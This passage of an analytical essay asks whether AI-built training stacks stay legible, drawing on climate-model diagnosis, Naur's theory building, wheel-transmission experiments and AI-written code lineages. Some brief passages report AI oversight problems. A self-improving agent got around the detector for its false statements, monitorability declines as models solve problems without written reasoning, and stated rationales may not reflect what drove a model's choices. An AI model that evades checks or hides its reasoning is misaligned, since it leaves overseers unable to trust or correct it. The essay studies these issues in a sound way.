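O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists routinely diagnose errors. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and his colleagues examined 15 atmospheric models and calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry for each model's energy budget to balance. In some models the heat flowed the wrong way, northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the simulated clouds, because earlier work had shown that models differed greatly in how clouds affected sunlight and heat. When they replaced the simulated values for the clouds' effect with satellite-era observations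 and redid the calculation, the heat flowed the right way.

In 2014, researchers compared four models' predictions of how spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere would affect the ozone layer. One model gave a different pattern of ozone loss, which they traced to chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles that only this model left out. In another case, three of four related models had different errors even though they shared a scheme for rising moist air, which researchers had thought might make their errors similar. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

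O'Loughlin's best-known example comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which was preparing a new version of its Community Earth System Model, CESM2. The team had checked the model repeatedly against the climate of the past century and a half. Then they switched to new data on emissions of *aerosols*, tiny particles that cool the planet partly by making clouds more reflective, and the simulation of the twentieth century went wrong. O'Loughlin describes the simulated temperatures as too high, but NCAR's own account, *NCAR's new climate model is running hot* (Snider 2019), reports that the simulated century warmed less than the real one.

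The team compared runs with the old and new data and traced the change mainly to the components that form clouds. O'Loughlin writes that this took nearly 300 runs of the model. Mayernik's *Credibility via Coupling* (2021), which O'Loughlin relies on, gives that figure for the whole development of the new version, so the diagnosis probably took fewer. Mayernik also reports that locating the change didn't settle what was at fault. The emissions data had contained errors, and the team had to ask whether the model, the data or both were wrong.

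These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that diagnosis is impossible, and O'Loughlin points out that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some errors. Lenhard and Winsberg can still say that diagnosis is "extremely difficult", but he thinks it is unclear what would satisfy them. A sceptic can answer any diagnosis by asking whether the clouds caused 100% of the error or only 50%, and no evidence from practice could then count against the sceptic's view.

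He also argues that their evidence doesn't fit their conclusion that a single model can't be analysed part by part. Their examples come from comparisons of dozens of models, which differed in many ways and were built by groups that each knew only their own. Those differences might be hard to explain even if any one model could be analysed part by part. Like NCAR, an AI laboratory studying its own stack can change one thing and run the system again.

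The argument also overstates entrenchment. Modelling centres sometimes rewrite large parts of their code, and better-founded parts do replace older ones. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how modellers improved their treatment of low clouds by adding physics that earlier schemes had left out. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. Partly because of such improvements, the panel concluded with high confidence in its sixth assessment that they will add to it.

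### The models that ran hot

NCAR repaired CESM2's simulation of the twentieth century by adjusting how the model responded to aerosols. But *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (2019) reports that these adjustments also changed how clouds react to warming. The model's *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, rose to 5.3°C, 1.3°C above its predecessor's. For about thirty years, model estimates had mostly fallen between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Several other centres' new models also had unusually high sensitivities.

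A simplified calculation shows how a model can match past warming even if its sensitivity is wrong. Let warming be $s(G-A)$, where $G$ is the heating from greenhouse gases, $A$ is the cooling from industrial aerosols and $s$ is the sensitivity. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity $s$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Aerosol cooling $A$ | 1 | 2 |
| Past century ($G=3$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
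| Future ($G=6$, same aerosols) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Ice age ($G=-6$, no industrial aerosols) | −3.0 | −6.0 |

Both models match the past century perfectly, because Model 2's stronger cooling makes up for its higher sensitivity. Further checks against that one number would not tell them apart. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) raises such compensation as a problem for anyone trying to repair the real models. Scientists replaced schemes one by one, which helped a great deal in finding the cause, but a change to a model's clouds might work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it.

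The NCAR scientists isolated one process after another and found that the biggest difference came from clouds and their interaction with aerosols. *The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2)* (Danabasoglu, Lamarque and colleagues, 2020) attributes the rise mainly to a combination of relatively small changes in how the model treats cloud particles and the lowest layer of air. The scientists were still unsure whether they had found a fault. The new clouds looked more realistic than the old ones, and Snider reports that the lead scientist, Andrew Gettelman, was more worried that the model might be right.

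Scientists settled much of this dispute by tracing a fault in the climate model CESM2 to one of its parts. When researchers used CESM2 to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, the simulation became unstable, which hadn't happened with the previous version. O'Loughlin and colleagues, one of whom works at NCAR, report that the model behaved as expected once scientists put back the older scheme for cloud particles. The scientists then found and corrected errors in how the new scheme specified some particle concentrations.

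Piecemeal repair worked, but only on the second attempt. The first attempt restored the model's simulation of the past but disrupted its simulation of the future, with effects on clouds that Gettelman said were not fully understood. The second succeeded because someone tested the model in a climate it hadn't been tuned for. The standard comparison runs hadn't revealed the problem, and the model responded to a gradual rise in carbon dioxide about as its predecessor had.

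O'Loughlin and colleagues now accept that climate models have fuzzy modularity, that people only partly understand the components, and that a complete explanation of a high sensitivity may be hard to find. They suggest that scientists may need a separate kind of understanding for interactions between components. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much understanding is enough.

### Finding a culprit and dividing the credit

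Suppose 20 changes separate a working model from a faulty one, and just one of them causes the fault. An engineer can undo ten changes and see whether the fault disappears, which shows which ten include the cause. Halving the remaining changes each time finds it in at most five runs. With 40 changes it takes at most six, so the search hardly gets harder as changes accumulate.

But this search requires the model to keep working when the engineer undoes half the changes, which entrenchment may prevent. It also requires the fault to have one main cause. If several small changes combine to produce the fault, as they did in CESM2, undoing half of them may remove only part of it, and the search no longer gives a clear result.

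Working out how much each part contributes is a different task. In the earlier example, components A and B together raised the score by 7 points. A's share is 4 if the engineer adds A first and 8 if B is already there. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that researchers also use to divide credit among a neural network's inputs, averages each part's share over all possible orders. It gives 6 points to A and 1 to B. Calculating it exactly requires the score of every possible configuration.

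But the division is only a convention. An engineer who knows all four scores, and knows why A and B help each other, learns nothing more about the system from being told that A's share is 6 points. Someone could also calculate every share exactly and have no idea why any of the parts work. Analytic understanding, as Lenhard and Winsberg define it, is therefore a poor measure of whether people understand a stack. They show convincingly that credit is hard to divide among tuned parts, but their argument leaves open whether people can discover the reasons behind those parts.

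### What could stand in for physics

Climate modellers had a lot of help that designers of training recipes lack. Gleckler's team had reason from physics to suspect the clouds before they had tested anything. They could also replace the simulated values for one part of the model with correct values from observations. Scientists can check a cloud scheme against actual clouds, but a learning rate has no counterpart in nature to check it against. Snider describes a field campaign over the Southern Ocean that found more liquid water and less ice in the clouds there than scientists had assumed.

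Partial theories of training could fill some of the gap. Researchers used the effective learning rate to work out which settings would trade off against weight decay, much as the energy budget led climate modellers to the clouds. Measurements inside a network can also help. Moonshot AI's engineers noticed Muon's side effect by watching attention scores rather than inferring it from the final error, though they had no independent way to know what the scores should be.

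The ice-age test may be the easiest thing to copy. A laboratory could train with an AI-designed recipe at several sizes, on unfamiliar data or for much longer than usual, since errors that cancel under one set of conditions may not cancel under another. The laboratory would have no geological record to check the results against, but it could run a simpler, better-understood recipe under the same conditions and look for any where the AI-designed one loses its advantage. O'Loughlin also proposes that modellers keep an *error repertoire*, a list of past errors with their sources and how people found them, and write down which errors they expect before they look at new results. A laboratory could do the same for its recipes with little effort.

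Designers can also choose parts whose purpose they know in advance. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe three neural networks that imitate the effects of rising moist air in a climate model. The first was unconstrained, the second had extra layers that forced its outputs to conserve energy and water, and the third was only penalised during training for failing to conserve them. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like that of its training data. In a climate 4°C warmer, it was less accurate than the other two, and its violations of the conservation laws grew several hundredfold.

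In the warmer climate, the penalty worked about as well as the extra layers, but the layers were easier to understand because the researchers could point to the part that enforced each law. Language has no known conservation laws to build in, so the closest equivalents in a training recipe are limits with a stated purpose, such as QK-Clip's cap on attention scores.

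## When the reasons for a design are lost

A limit with a stated purpose stays easy to understand only while somebody remembers the purpose. A component's *design rationale* consists of the reasons its designer chose it and the alternatives the designer rejected. QK-Clip's rationale is unusually complete because Su Jianlin published an account of the earlier repairs that had failed. Without that account, an engineer who found QK-Clip in Kimi K2 might waste expensive training runs retrying those repairs.

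When a rationale is missing, someone may have had a reason but didn't record it, and it may survive in a colleague's memory or an old message. Or there may never have been a reason beyond the score. A perfect record of how SwiGLU came about would list every variant Shazeer tried and every error he measured, but it wouldn't include an explanation of why gating helps, because he didn't know. Better record-keeping can preserve only the reasons designers had, and finding any others takes new experiments or new mathematics.

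Someone who inherits a stack often can't tell whether the reason for a design was lost or never existed, and may spend weeks looking for one that never existed. A reason that has been preserved can also be wrong. Batch normalization was published with a clear explanation of why it worked, and textbooks repeated that explanation even though it was wrong.

### Naur on what documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that documents can't fully convey designers' reasons, even when the designers write them down. He held that the main product of programming is a *theory* in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of an activity means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone with the theory of a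 program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, explain why it is the way it is, and respond sensibly when a customer wants something changed.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B arranged to get the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, although the documents discussed them at length. The patches would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there.

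Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible in the code, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective. Software engineers now call this kind of loss *knowledge vaporization*.

His second case is a program of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly ran into problems that the original programmers solved easily.

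Naur's explanation is that changing a program well depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could write down rules for recognizing such resemblances, any more than for recognizing a face or a tune. A change can also usually be made in many correct ways that all produce the same behaviour, and only someone with the theory can tell which are natural extensions and which are patches. An AI designer that judges changes by their scores misses this difference, because the scores measure only behaviour.

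Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody wants a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called reviving a program from its documents alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

Naur's two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved, are thin support for such a strong conclusion. Group B's documents contained the relevant information, but the group had trouble applying it, and more time or practice with the code might have helped. Naur also allows that a new team might build a different theory from the original, which he considers a drawback because the new theory may not match the code. But a different theory can also improve legibility, as when Santurkar and colleagues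 developed a better theory of batch normalization than its inventors had.

### Designers that forget

Naur assumed that theories are held by people, who stay with a project for years and can teach newcomers. An AI designer's knowledge of a particular project is mostly in its *context*, the text it has read and written during the current session. This context is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. The session normally doesn't change the model's weights, so the next one starts with the same general skill but no memory of the work. By Naur's standard, this is equivalent to the team breaking up after every session. Eventually the laboratory also replaces the model.

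That is too pessimistic in one respect, because a new session of the same model has the same habits of thought as the old one, while group B consisted of different people from group A. The new session will probably notice many of the same resemblances when it reads the same notes, so it is more like a member of group A who has forgotten the work. This advantage shrinks when a model with different training takes over. A laboratory can keep the old model and question it, but the old model would have to reconstruct its reasons from the saved text.

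People are in a worse position than the next session. Naur thought newcomers acquire a theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as people learn a musical instrument. An engineer who questions an AI designer while it works, and tries out changes under its guidance, gets something like that apprenticeship. If one session hands over to the next with no person involved, no human has ever had the theory, so engineers can't ask a former colleague to explain it.

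### The wheel experiment

A well-known experiment suggests that progress can continue without the theories behind a design, which would make their loss harder to notice. Maxime Derex and three colleagues, who published the results in 2019, gave students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that could sit in any of 12 positions. The students had to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine its speed. Weights close to the axle let the wheel spin up more easily, and a centre of mass placed up and towards the slope gives it a better start.

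The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student. Payment depended partly on how well that next student did. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved more than 70% of the gain still available after the first student. Scores on the prediction test went from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47, so the students at the end of the chains understood the wheels no better than the students at the start.

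In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next student. The wheels didn't improve any faster, and understanding barely changed, although it was slightly better in the last generation. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, while 15 received a theory about how close the weights should be to the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about only one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it. They did better than others on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other.

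The second set of chains is more worrying for anyone who hopes that written reasons will keep a stack understandable. The inherited theories were mostly incomplete rather than false, but they still kept people from running the experiments that would have completed them.

### Whether the students really understood nothing

A team in Lyon led by Osiurak suspected that the prediction test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, which could have hidden real knowledge. Random guessing would average 3.3 out of 10, so the Lille scores were not far above chance. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote two longer tests without that option. In their chains, understanding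 increased along with speed.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and raised a different objection, that participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them. Scores on that test were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. The researchers therefore also graded, from 0 to 4, the theories that participants wrote for their successors. These grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels.

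This is a good reason to doubt that understanding stayed the same in Lille, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Everyone in the Gothenburg chains inherited both wheels and theories, so a person late in a chain could have copied a fast wheel and a good theory without using one to get the other.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, approached that question by making understanding impossible for some participants. They had 900 people, again in chains of five, adjust four weights or sliders. Some saw a simulated wheel, and others saw abstract sliders that followed the wheel's physics. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the 20,736 possible settings, so there was nothing to understand and finding a good setting was pure luck.

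Payoffs rose across generations even with the shuffled settings, because people kept the lucky finds they inherited. A regular structure helped, but much of its advantage in the first experiment was accidental. People tend to start with all four sliders in matching positions, and those settings happen to do well with the real wheel. When a second experiment removed this coincidence, people with a structure to learn still earned about 4 pence more per attempt, out of a possible 40, but most of their lead came in the first three generations. After that, the better settings were close to ones where the wheel wouldn't roll at all, and a rough idea of the physics no longer helped people decide which way to move the sliders. Seeing an actual wheel made no difference to payoffs.

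So understanding speeds up improvement, especially early on, but improvement can happen without it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, also reports that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary on interviews with Hadza hunters about their bows, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

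However, none of these experiments involved adding new parts on top of unexplained ones. The fifth student's wheel has the same four weights as the first student's, and a physicist could explain either one with the same two principles. Derex makes this point himself in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022), where he distinguishes optimizing a fixed design from bringing in new physical effects, as when bicycle makers added a chain drive and no longer needed enormous front wheels for speed. Optimizing can work without understanding. Over centuries, the sound holes of the violin's ancestors changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which doubled the power efficiency of the air resonance. Copying errors and selection could account for the rate of that change.

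Derex thinks that adding new effects usually takes more causal reasoning, because many effects are useless until someone combines them with others. Adding effects also gives each generation more to learn. In an experiment where people made axes, used them to cut logs and built totem poles from the logs, those who inherited more spent longer recreating it and had less time to add anything. His argument gives some support to the idea that stacks get harder to understand as they grow, but it concerns the burden of learning what earlier people knew and has little bearing on parts that nobody ever understood.

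The wheel experiments also kept the task the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that reasons become valuable when circumstances change. People can prepare manioc safely for generations without knowing what each step is for, but if the usual materials run out, someone who knows the purpose of a step can find a substitute. For a training recipe, the change might be a larger model or a different kind of data.

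### Explaining a chain of five

If a designer chose component 5 to suit component 4, an explanation of 5 has to mention 4. If 4 was there to suit 3, the explanation seems to need 3 as well, and so on down the stack. Here is an invented chain of this kind:

1. Batch normalization.
2. A high learning rate, which normalization makes possible.
3. A warm-up period of small training steps, because the high learning rate crashed early training.
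4. A cap that shrinks any training step above a fixed size, because a few steps became enormous when the warm-up ended.
5. A filter that removes documents full of repeated text, because they kept triggering the cap.

Even if each component's explanation depends on the explanations of all the components below it, the work needn't grow faster than the number of components. Someone who starts at the bottom and keeps each explanation writes five explanations for five components. But they have to write them in order, and errors accumulate. Suppose each explanation has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. For a stack of ten, it is about 35%.

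But explaining the filter only requires knowing what the cap does, which fits in one line. It doesn't require knowing why anyone added the cap, or anything about the warm-up. A document full of repetition produces a very large training step. The cap shrinks the whole step, including the part that came from other documents in the same batch, so the network learns less from them. Removing the repetitive documents prevents this. A researcher can check the explanation by recording which batches trigger the cap and confirming that the filter stops helping when the cap is off.

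The regress therefore stops wherever someone can describe a component's behaviour without referring to its history. In 2017, van Laarhoven explained what weight decay does in normalized networks, a year before Santurkar and colleagues showed that the accepted reason for using normalization was wrong. The mistake did not affect his explanation, which relied only on the formula for normalization. The explanation of QK-Clip likewise relies only on the fact that Muon had pushed the attention scores up.

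An explanation that stops at a formula is more secure than one that stops at an observation, because a formula holds in every network that uses it. Researchers observed that Muon inflates attention scores in certain models, but this did not hold when a student model learned from a copy of itself. An observation can support an explanation under the conditions in which it was made, but predicting what will happen under other conditions requires explaining the observation itself.

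Sometimes there is no component at which the explanation can stop. Suppose component 4 is a setting of 0.37 found by an automatic search, instead of a cap, and the filter helps at 0.37 but not at 0.3 or 0.5. Knowing that the setting is 0.37 doesn't explain why the filter helps, even though it describes component 4 completely. We would also have to know what the 0.37 makes up for. That might be a quirk of the warm-up, which might in turn depend on the learning rate. The subtraction of 2 minutes in the delivery-time example had the same problem.

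Whether opacity compounds therefore depends largely on what kind of parts AI designers add. Explanations stay short when each part has a job that can be described, however many parts there are, but they grow long when the parts are finely tuned numbers, each fitted to the ones before. A laboratory has some control over this, because it can require a designer to write down what each new component is supposed to guarantee and then check the guarantee directly, as programmers test a function against its specification.

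### What the records of an AI designer can supply

People keep poor records of their designs because they forget to write down failed experiments or are in a hurry, as the designers of Trinity Large were when they made six untested changes. But everything an AI designer does passes through software as text or code, so a laboratory can automatically keep a fuller record than Group B had: earlier versions of the system, each experiment the designer ran, the alternatives it dropped, and any reasons it wrote down.

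Stored experiments are the most dependable part of a design record. If a designer logged that it tried eight settings and kept the best, anyone can rerun them, and the result doesn't depend on the designer's honesty or self-knowledge. People can also learn from such a log that a component never had a rationale, which saves them from searching for one.

Written reasons need more caution, because a model may not write down what decided its choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI agents are weakening. Models now solve harder problems without writing out any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,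 that some of the decline came faster than they had anticipated. These tests were about catching misbehaviour, not documenting designs, but a model that can solve hard problems without written working can presumably choose a learning rate that way too.

The harm from losing a designer's reasons depends on what people need them for. Reconstructing the history of a choice requires knowing what drove it, but understanding the component requires only a true explanation, whatever its origin. A sincere reason can be wrong, as it was for batch normalization, and a reason that an AI designer makes up afterward can be right, so both kinds need testing. For example, if a designer writes that it added a cap because some training steps were enormous, people can check the size of the steps in the logs.

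A false reason still does damage before anyone tests it by directing attention to the wrong experiments, as the half-true theories did in Lille. Shazeer admitted that he had no explanation, but a language model that has to fill in a box marked "reason" will nearly always produce something plausible, so a stack full of unexplained components could look thoroughly documented. Laboratories should accept "the score went up and nobody knows why" as an entry.

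People can have an honest and complete archive and still not understand the design, which is the problem Naur described. AI laboratories can measure this problem more easily than Naur's programmers could. They can hold back the results of some recorded experiments, give the rest of the archive to an engineer who didn't work on the system, and have the engineer predict what happened when the designer removed the cap or doubled the learning rate. If the predictions are no better than guesses, the engineer hasn't learned the theory of the design from the archive.

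## When AI systems build on what earlier AI systems made

AI agents have been extending the work of earlier AI agents since at least 2025, so laboratories already have real stacks on which to run a test like this, but nobody appears to have done so. The published results are mostly scores, speeds and costs. Evidence about human understanding has to come from the details, such as what each version inherited and whether people can say why the inherited parts help.

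### AI-written code at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spend as many hours reading code as they did in 2024, each line now gets about an eighth as much reading time.

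Anthropic calls code good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. The second criterion is close to legibility, and the evidence that Claude's code meets it is much weaker. Anthropic assesses whether the code works by measuring how often Claude finishes a task without needing correction. This rate reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. The only evidence Anthropic offers that people can understand and build on the code is the opinions of its staff. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, but not everyone agrees.

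Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers must still check AI-written code line by line. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Reading code line by line can show what it computes, but seldom shows why a training setting helps. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

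AI agents can also make a large system easier to investigate. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers but little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a single debugging option in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

AI generated 75% of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers reviewed that code. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure measures human involvement, which doesn't require understanding. Someone who tells an agent to try a higher learning rate has steered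 it, even if neither can explain why the higher rate works.

None of these percentages measures how many unexplained components a model contains, because much of a company's code has nothing to do with how its models learn. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing software by a factor of a thousand. Those repairs count as AI-written code, but no model is built on them.

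### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Public experiments are much smaller, but outsiders can see what each version inherited. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) begins with one coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the program changes. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and stores it in an archive if it still runs and can edit code. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, including one with a low score.

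The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Every change would therefore come with a reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores instead of proofs, which makes self-modification practical but removes the guarantee that anyone knows why a change works.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the experimenters used the same agent to make the changes in every round, the SWE-bench score reached only 39%, so part of the gain came from agents inheriting better ways to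 modify themselves. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a similar rise for another system, from 17% to 53% on a sample of the same bug-repair problems.

A programmer can say in one sentence what each of the changes listed by Li and colleagues does, and can see why it should help. Later agents could view the relevant lines of a file without viewing the whole file, and could replace an exact piece of text without rewriting the rest. They detected when a proposed repair was empty and tried again. They summarized the conversation when it grew too long for the model, and they wrote several solutions and picked the best. In the five-component chain described earlier, an explanation can stop at parts like these.

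However, a description of an agent's aim doesn't predict its score. Two agents in the experiment both aimed at finer-grained editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The difference came from how they carried out the idea, or perhaps from what else they had inherited. A stated aim can also be misleading. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu surveying self-improvement research, reports that when the goal was to reduce the agent's false statements, the system sometimes got around the mechanism that detected them.

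Li and colleagues report only ablations that vary the search procedure, such as dropping the archive. None removes an inherited change from the best agent, so they can't show whether later changes depend on earlier ones. The lineage is also shorter than 80 generations. Only 51.3% of the children could still edit code, and only those could become parents, so no line of descent could contain more than about 41 of them.

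### autoresearch, change by change

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a similar loop for training language models. An agent edits a small training program, trains a model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). Karpathy introduced it with a joke set in the future, when the 10,205th generation of the code has "grown beyond human comprehension". The actual code is still short, and people can follow many of the changes.

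Fortune (2026) reports criticism that this repeats AutoML, a kind of automated search that laboratories have used for years. But AutoML tends to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary rules, whereas a language model can read research papers and form a hypothesis before making a change. This matters for legibility because the model may then have a reason for the change that can be recorded.

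Garry's List reproduces the results of an early session, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One of the first was to halve the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. In its note, the agent gave the reason as "more steps". This is a good explanation, because smaller batches allow more steps in five minutes. It also suggests that the change would stop helping if training lasted much longer. The agent also lengthened the period of falling learning rates at the end of training, but its explanation for that change did little more than restate the result that a longer period helps.

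A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure pointed out that the last change the agent kept was to the random seed, from 42 to 137. The seed is an arbitrary number that determines a run's random choices, so any improvement from changing it is luck. Since the change came last, nothing else in that session could depend on it. If it had come first, the agent would have compared every later idea with a lucky result and might have rejected some useful ones.

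Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training a small language model from start to finish, has a longer record. Its *Leaderboard* tracks how many hours eight processors need to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests.

| Run (2026) | Main change | Hours | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, January 29 | Starting point | 3.04 | None needed |
| 2, February 2 | Less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | Each step is slightly worse but much faster |
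| 3, February 5 | Batch doubled | 2.76 | The old size suited a smaller model |
| 4, March 3 | New training text | 2.02 | None, although three other data sets had made results worse |
| 5, March 9 | About 20 changes found by autoresearch | 1.80 | Known for some |

People made the first four runs. They doubled the batch size, starting from roughly the size that the agent later halved. This fits the agent's explanation, since their model was larger and trained for hours. The biggest improvement came from a change of data set in Run 4, and the record contains no explanation of why this data set succeeded where three others had failed. Karpathy also noticed that reading the same data in a different order could give slightly better results. This surprised him because the documents had already been in random order, and he left it for later investigation. The AI designer of Run 5 therefore started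 from a system that already contained things its human designers hadn't explained.

In Run 5, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model over two days and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two of the problems the agent found. The attention calculation lacked a scaler, a number that multiplies the scores and so controls how sharply the model can focus on a few words. One group of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularization, the kind of restraint that weight decay provides.

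Both were omissions that an engineer can recognize once somebody points them out. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that skilled people had maintained the code for months without noticing that the value embeddings were unrestrained. So an AI designer can remove an oddity from a stack as well as build on one. But the leaderboard lists all 20 or so changes as one improvement, and anyone who starts from the current version of nanochat inherits them together.

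gu-log also reports that the 20 gains were additive, which would count against the idea that components in a stack interact strongly. That depends on how Karpathy measured them. If he tested each change with the earlier ones in place, the gains had to add up to the total, as they would even for the interacting components A and B in the earlier example. To show that the changes don't interact, somebody would have to test each one separately on the original model.

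There is better evidence that the bundle as a whole doesn't depend on one particular setting. The agent found the changes on a 12-layer model, and they worked on a 24-layer one too. The improvement is also larger than the random variation between runs. Seven identical repetitions of Run 4 averaged 0.2571 on the leaderboard's tests, and three fell below the required 0.2565. Five repetitions of Run 5 averaged 0.2690 with less training.

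nanochat's rules probably helped to keep the stack understandable. Its maintainers weigh an improvement against how much it bloats the code and how esoteric it seems, and they require changes to be principled enough to work in models of other sizes. An agent left to select by score alone would face no such test, and neither would its successors.

### AI contributions to stacks made by people

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined a much longer public lineage, the NanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026). Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, each starting from the code of earlier records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record introduced Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot AI later used for Kimi K2.

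Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate on a scale of how non-obvious the idea was. It cautions that four cases are too few to show a difference between agents and people, whose recent contributions look similar. The scale also doesn't measure how well people understand why an idea works. METR gave its highest rating, breakthrough, to Muon, and researchers still disagree about why Muon works. METR rated lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15 as shallow because anyone could think of trying it, though they might not be able to explain why 15 is better.

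One of the AI agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting named `window_size`. Human contributors had missed this for months, although every record came with public code and a description. During that time, people who read the code would have been wrong about what it computed. An engineer who tested whether the setting mattered would have measured no effect and might have wrongly concluded that it didn't. It is usually easy to learn what a component computes by reading its code, but this can fail in a long stack.

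METR also warns that the speedrun includes only ideas that worked, so it lacks failed attempts like those that made QK-Clip's rationale useful.

People also build on work by AI agents. AI Engineer (2026), a report on a conference for programmers, describes OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model within tight limits on size and computation. Aiden, an agent built by Weco, made seven of the 47 accepted records. The report suggests judging such work by whether other engineers can merge, copy and build on it. This standard is useful, but work can meet it even when engineers don't understand it, as SwiGLU did for years.

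### AIDE² and AlphaEvolve

Weco has also built AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does research tasks, such as building machine-learning models and speeding up programs for graphics processors. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) says the company announced the system on July 14, 2026. The Huxiu survey reports that it ran unsupervised for eight days and 100 rounds, rejecting about 90% of the proposals and keeping seven successively stronger versions. On three benchmarks that it hadn't used during development, it beat a version that engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

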